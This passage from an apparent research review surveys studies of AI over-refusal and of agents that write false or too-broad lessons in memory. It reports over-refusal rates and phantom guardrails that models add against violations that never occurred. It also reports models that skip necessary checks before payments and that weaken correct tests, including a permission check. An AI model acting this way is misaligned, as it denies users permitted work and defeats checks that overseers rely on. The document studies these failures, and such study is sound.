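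What over-refusal does support is competition among cues. A harmless phrase attracts refusals when it keeps company with a harmful one, and loses much of that power when the model sees it without the harmful one. Closeness in time can't explain this, because every word of the request comes before the same refusal. Counting contingencies explains it well. If every training request about a filing cabinet ends in a refusal and no other harmless request does, the cabinet predicts refusal perfectly:

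contingency = p(refusal | cabinet) − p(refusal | no cabinet and no harm) = 1 − 0 = 1

Even a learner that counted without error would find the same contingency for the cabinet as for the burglary, just as a diner who always eats the sauce with the olives can't separate their effects. The learner also needs to understand why burglary is the reason to refuse. Kim and Kim's results suggest that including reasons in the training data provides some of this understanding, but a model can also learn to write good reasons without relying on them.

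Delayed or infrequent punishment could still make the same problem worse, but showing this would require experiments that vary the delay or frequency, and none of these did.

### How often current models refuse harmless requests

The models in these experiments were small, and their training was much simpler than a leading developer's. Leading models seldom refuse ordinary requests. *HealMed* (2026) asked several models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 3,600 responses from each. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused in 0.06 per cent of its responses, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. The older GPT-4o refused in 0.44 per cent of its responses overall, but in 2 per cent of those in Zulu.

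Developers report similar progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". XSTest, the standard test of toxic-sounding requests, is now too easy to distinguish the best models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 for six developers' models, and Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated. XSTest also includes unsafe requests, so these scores don't measure only how often a model answers harmless requests.

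Results differ for specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 biology research prompts, in sets of three that keep the framing the same and vary only the risk. On its leaderboard, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 91 per cent of the benign prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 refused none.

A model can rarely refuse harmless prompts and still be unable to distinguish them from dangerous ones. The leaderboard therefore also gives a score equal to the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the rate on harmless prompts, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Kimi scored 0.09 because it refused almost everything. GPT-5.4 Mini rarely refused harmless prompts, so its score of 0.06 means that it refused only about one in ten of the prompts it should have refused.

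Some refusals also come from a separate classifier, not from the model. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 that the classifiers would continue to block some benign uses as a precaution. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut that earlier model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A refusal may therefore result from a cautious threshold that the developer chose and can change without retraining the model.

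## False lessons that AI agents write after failures

A model learns over-refusal from hundreds of examples, but an agent that keeps notes can change its behaviour after one failure. As in Reflexion, the model reads the lessons from earlier runs before starting a new one, without retraining. This is the closest AI parallel to Seligman's dinner, because one rare bad outcome can shape what the agent does from then on.

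A note can also have a larger effect than a single penalty in training. An agent with "never open configuration files" in its notes may stop opening them on its next run.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading notes, where managing means summarising, merging and deleting them. The notes affect what the agent does, and its actions become material for new notes, so one bad entry can cause problems over many steps. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) similarly argues that chance associations, which normally disappear when a conversation ends, come back whenever the agent reads a note that contains them.

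True warnings can get lost too. In Du's example, a user tells an agent on its first day never to call the live database. After a few rounds of summarising, the instruction has dropped out of the agent's notes, and the agent calls the database.

### A failure that was only bad luck

In October 2026 Nakayashiki tested whether the lesson a model writes about a chance failure can affect an agent's next decision. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent.

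In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool because it was more reliable, and the tool failed with a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson, using instructions from the memory system ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model received the log, the lesson and news of the failure, and named the tool it would use first in the next run.

One more failure hardly changes the odds that a tool will work. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2 to 83.8 per cent, still far above the worse tool's 60.4 per cent.

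Across 11 models, the new sessions still chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. That rate was 0.4 per cent both when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson and when the note was a lesson written after the better tool succeeded. All the sessions saw the same log and were told of the same failure, so the difference came from the note.

Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because a recent failure can mean that a tool is still broken. With the figures in the sample task, switching is the better choice if the chance of that is more than about 28 per cent. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and there the lesson raised the switching rate by only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, which left open whether failures were independent, it raised the rate by about 18 points. But models with an irrelevant note had the same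 facts and almost never switched.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the failure. In one of its lessons, Opus described a single failure as normal variation. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse tool 5 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Luna 3 per cent. The table shows the other six, together with two changes to the writing instructions that Nakayashiki tried as remedies:

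| Model | Usual lesson | Writer asked to judge the decision | Same instruction after success and failure | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
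| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

One remedy added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The other replaced ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one, which also let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change. Both helped on average, but neither did much for Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki tested them only on failures caused purely by chance, so they might also make a model ignore a tool that really is broken.

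Some of the misleading lessons were sensible in their original setting. After a backup tool failed, Qwen wrote a lesson to try the other tool in the same run. In the next session, Qwen applied this at the start of a new run and chose the worse tool before anything had gone wrong. Kimi and Grok almost never obeyed a planted note with an unexplained order to use the worse tool, but they sometimes made the same mistake by following their own lessons.

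Bad luck affected later choices more than good luck did. When the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the lesson chose it next time in 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent for models given an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's failure instruction may partly explain the difference between bad and good luck, because the model has to say why the run failed, which assumes that something was wrong with the run.

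The study does not show lasting avoidance like Seligman's. When the models were told that the better tool had just succeeded, the same failure lesson led them to choose the worse tool only 0.2 per cent of the time. The study also did not test a note that recorded the failure without giving advice, so the effect could come partly from mentioning the failure twice. The models read one lesson once, named a tool without running it, and had a reliable log to check. An agent without such a log might be easier to mislead, but Nakayashiki did not test that or estimate how often real agents face this situation.

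### Wrong diagnoses that repeat themselves

Nakayashiki's scripted agents had done nothing wrong, but an agent that has made a real mistake can also write a lesson that blames the wrong thing. *Honest Lying* examined the notes of agents that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, and did household chores in a text simulation. In 16 of the 50 tasks that led to any notes, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although it received the correct task again before every attempt.

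The researchers then deleted the notes before each attempt. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks on its first attempt, after previously needing seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts even without notes, so false notes were not the main obstacle in most cases.

The paper attributes the wrong diagnoses to feedback that was only pass or fail. When a program listed the actions that had no effect, 86 per cent of notes named the right object, but the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, always named the right object and solved two.

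In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that a false note can do harm. They left 13 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring for 30 hours and gave them no task. They then tested the agents on building and throwing. The notes mostly helped. When asked to put objects on the island's highest point, experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and new ones placed 3.5.

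One experienced agent, however, was a poor builder. It had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this false belief and ran both versions of the agent five times. The edited version built significantly taller towers. This is only one belief in one agent, but the researchers changed nothing except the notes, so they could tell that the belief was holding the agent back.

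Another agent recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but later tried again from higher up and succeeded. An agent that fully trusted its notes would not have tried again, so it would not have discovered the mistake, as in the hot stove effect.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that an agent can relearn a deleted false lesson from the remaining records of runs that the lesson influenced. For example, an agent that wrongly avoids configuration files will build up many records of successful runs in which it opened none. The researchers found links between old and new lessons that fit this explanation but do not prove it.

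A false association in memory can also override what a model has just worked out. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked a doubling step with the word "Tuesday". Given an arithmetic problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent identified 61 as the answer, then doubled it anyway and gave 122. This is a little like the cancer patients who still disliked the food even though they knew the drugs had made them sick, except that nothing had harmed this agent.

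### Lessons that are true but too broad

A lesson can identify the right cause and still mislead if the agent applies it too widely. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The writer may leave out the conditions under which the lesson holds, or the reader may ignore conditions that are in the note.

In one experiment, users told a model how uncritical feedback had hurt them, and the model could save notes. One user, for instance, had failed an exam, and another had submitted a report that someone approved without checking. In later sessions the model judged 40 sound arguments. Without notes, the five models tested found false flaws in at most 4 per cent of them. With notes, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 60 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 65 per cent. These models had turned one person's account of harm into a general rule to criticise.

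Notes can weaken caution in the same way. In another experiment, users asked the model to stop checking with them during minor coding chores. Later, in simulated high-stakes tasks such as making a large payment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check 66 to 81 per cent of the time with notes from those sessions, compared with less than 1 per cent without notes. Of 599 such notes assessed, 93 per cent were rated broader than the user's request. The notes were far more harmful than the original transcript on tasks with a single decision, but the transcript was often about as harmful on tasks with a batch of decisions, so writing notes more carefully would not be enough to solve the problem.

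*MemEvoBench* (2026) reports that vivid stories in an agent's memory can outweigh general guidance. An agent with a note that coffee once relieved someone's migraine may recommend coffee and give too little weight to medical caution.

### Testing a lesson before trusting it

If false lessons persist because nobody checks them, a memory system could store each lesson with its evidence. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 runs in which agents with notes failed tasks that they had solved three times out of three without notes. A judge model traced 52 per cent of the failures to a note that the agent had followed, most often one that was itself wrong. One wrong note was the rule that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, even though the run it came from contradicted it.

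Their system links each lesson to the run that produced it and prompts the agent to check that run when the lesson is unclear, conflicts with another or comes from a failure. Agents with these links failed 4.5 per cent of the tasks they could usually solve without notes, compared with 6.5 per cent for agents with the lessons alone. But agents that repeated the tasks without notes failed 9.7 per cent, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for many failures that appear to be caused by memory.

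Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, try to refute a lesson before storing it. In a preliminary study they found that vague, broad lessons did more damage on other tasks than specific ones, and that narrowing a lesson could sometimes remove the harm and keep the benefit. Their system therefore writes each lesson with a condition for when it applies, then tests it temporarily on three sets of tasks. It stores the lesson only if

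gain where it should help ≥ η, failures where it might mislead ≤ δ, and damage to tasks already solved ≤ β

where η, δ and β are limits that the developer sets. If a lesson fails only in certain situations, the system narrows the condition once and tests again. With this method, 3.6 per cent of stored lessons turned out to be harmful.

The method needs tasks that a program can score, and rare harms take many trials to test. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid an action that causes a failure one time in 20. A tester would need 59 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With fewer trials, the tester could easily reject a true warning. If the harm is a deleted customer database, the trials also have to take place in a simulation.

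Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's system keeps records of past runs instead of storing lessons. It writes new guidance for each task when that helps, then discards it. With one open model, it completed 96 per cent of simulated household chores, compared with about 85 per cent for a system that stored its lessons. Discarding the guidance stops a false lesson from being carried over as a note, but the agent could still draw the same lesson again from the records.

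### Guardrails against failures that never happened

Some developers let a model improve the software around an agent, for instance by adding filters and guardrails after failures. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what such a model does when nothing has gone wrong. They showed five models logs of a simple board game in which every move was marked legal. The models could add guardrails from a menu, including one against a rule violation that never occurred in the logs.

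When the games had no notable pattern, the models never added this guard in 60 runs. When some games included repeated moves to the same square, which the rules allowed, the models added it in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not happened. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15.

The models made this mistake only when several conditions held together. Three other patterns, none of which resembled a rule from real board games, never caused it in 180 runs. It also disappeared when the researchers said the list of rules was complete, or when they stopped describing the games as failures to fix. This fits the view that prior expectations influence what gets blamed for a failure, since the models read a familiar kind of rule into a harmless pattern.

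In another test, models could add guards over four rounds but not remove them. The instructions no longer mentioned failures, but 11 of 60 runs still ended with the unnecessary guard. A guard against something that never happens always appears to work, much as some people felt sure they were keeping the word "bad" off a screen where it never appeared. When the researchers accepted a guard only if the model could point to a confirmed failure that the guard prevented, they never accepted the unnecessary one, and the models still added the useful ones every time.

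The guard blocked no legal moves, so it did little harm here. A similar guard on a real server might block useful work, but this experiment did not test that.

### Models that repeat a failure or soon forget it

Models can become more likely to repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) tested eight small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on three board and puzzle games. After an illegal move, the conversation included the move and a message that it was illegal. On average, this made each token (a word or part of one) of the failed move about four times as likely as before.

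Almost all of the increase came from having the move in the text. The failure message and an instruction not to repeat failed moves made little difference. Describing the failure without including the move removed most of the effect. Four of the eight models clearly showed the pattern, while one became less likely to repeat the move. Legal but losing moves did not have this effect. Leading agents use far larger models, so this result may not apply to them.

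Other models overreact to a failure and then forget it. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) gave people and two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 choices between two options. In one game, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky one gave 1 point nine times in ten and took away 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose the risky option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 to 90 per cent for the models, depending on the model and how it saw past results.

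Right after a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option, but two rounds later the loss had almost no effect on their choices. In this game, a rule of picking whichever option paid best in the last round matched 81 to 98 per cent of the models' choices and 67 per cent of people's. Players also saw what the option they had not chosen would have paid, so they still got evidence about the risky option when they avoided it.

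Together with Nakayashiki's study, this suggests that written notes might matter most for rare failures, because a note can remind the model of a failure it would otherwise ignore. This is still a guess, because the lessons in Nakayashiki's study had almost no effect once the latest run had gone well.

### Which results concern safety

Most of these findings are about ordinary task choices, such as which tool to use or how to stack blocks. The guard in the board game looked like a safety rule, but it wasn't written in response to a failure and it protected nobody. Liang and colleagues, however, studied safety behaviour and found that the notes mainly made models less careful. In one experiment, models updated outdated software tests and wrote notes on how they did it. Using those notes, they later weakened correct tests that had caught real faults, such as a permission check that gave administrator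 rights to an unknown user.

Caution can also spread within a conversation. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of earlier refusals before legitimate agent tasks. With 20 refusals in the conversation, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8 per cent of the tasks, up from none, while the larger of two Qwen3 models refused only 0.8 per cent. But the examples were the model's own refusals, and no harm had followed any action.

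Some designers have anticipated false safety lessons. The instructions in *SafeCoEvo* (2026) require an agent writing safety lessons to distinguish a block by a safety system from an ordinary failure such as a timeout. The agent should also prefer a narrow lesson when the evidence supports both caution and usefulness.

None of these studies shows an agent that caused real damage, blamed a harmless step and then avoided that step as a safety rule. The separate parts have some support, but nobody has combined them in one experiment.

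### An experiment on spurious safety heuristics

A direct test could use the earlier example of an agent that has to free up disk space on a server. Researchers would script the records of 20 runs on a simulated server, only one of which ends with the loss of customer data. A clean-up tool causes the loss, and its name is invented so that a model can't guess the cause from the name alone. In the failed run the agent also opens a settings file, which does no harm. A model then writes a lesson with all 20 records available, and new sessions work on tasks for which opening that file is useful.

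The agent would always open the file just before the alarm about lost data, but would run the harmful tool either one step or 20 steps before opening the file. If closeness in time matters, the agent should avoid the file more in new sessions after the longer delay.

Rarity and novelty need more care, because they change what the records can show. The loss happens once in 20 runs throughout, but the tool that causes it can be rare or common, and the settings file can be familiar or new:

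| Harmful tool used in | Settings file opened in | Losses with and without the tool | Losses with and without the file | Where the records point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failed run only | All 20 runs | 1 of 1, 0 of 19 | 1 of 20, no comparison | The tool |
| The failed run only | The failed run only | 1 of 1, 0 of 19 | 1 of 1, 0 of 19 | Both equally |
| All 20 runs | All 20 runs | 1 of 20, no comparison | 1 of 20, no comparison | Both equally |
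| All 20 runs | The failed run only | 1 of 20, no comparison | 1 of 1, 0 of 19 | The file |

If an agent opened the file in all 20 runs and used the tool only once, its records are evidence against the tool, and it has no good reason to avoid the file. When the tool is common and the file is new, even an agent that counts perfectly would suspect the file. Avoiding the file would then be a reasonable mistake, and it would be more useful to measure how quickly the agent stops avoiding it when further runs show that it is harmless.

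Researchers should run each version twice, once where the failure loses customer data and once where the job stops without damaging anything. If agents avoid the file equally in both, they have learned an ordinary task preference. An agent that has learned a safety heuristic should avoid the file more after the data loss, give safety as its reason, and keep refusing to use the file after a user explains that it is needed. Researchers should also count how often the agent still runs the harmful tool, since a false rule is worse if it leaves the real danger in place.

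Other sessions would get an irrelevant note, or a note that records the loss without advice. Nakayashiki names the loss-only note as the most direct next control.

Two delays, the four combinations in the table and two kinds of harm would make 16 conditions. If false avoidance rose from 2 to 10 per cent of tasks, about 135 tasks per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. That is about 2,160 tasks for each model. Nakayashiki's study of 11 models cost $543 in total, but running complete tasks would cost more than asking a model to name a tool.

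The agents would then continue for another 50 runs. Some could avoid the file, and others would have to open it, as in response prevention with people. Researchers could also turn the same 20 scripts into training rollouts and penalise the one with the data loss, to compare what an agent learns from a penalty with what it learns from its own note.
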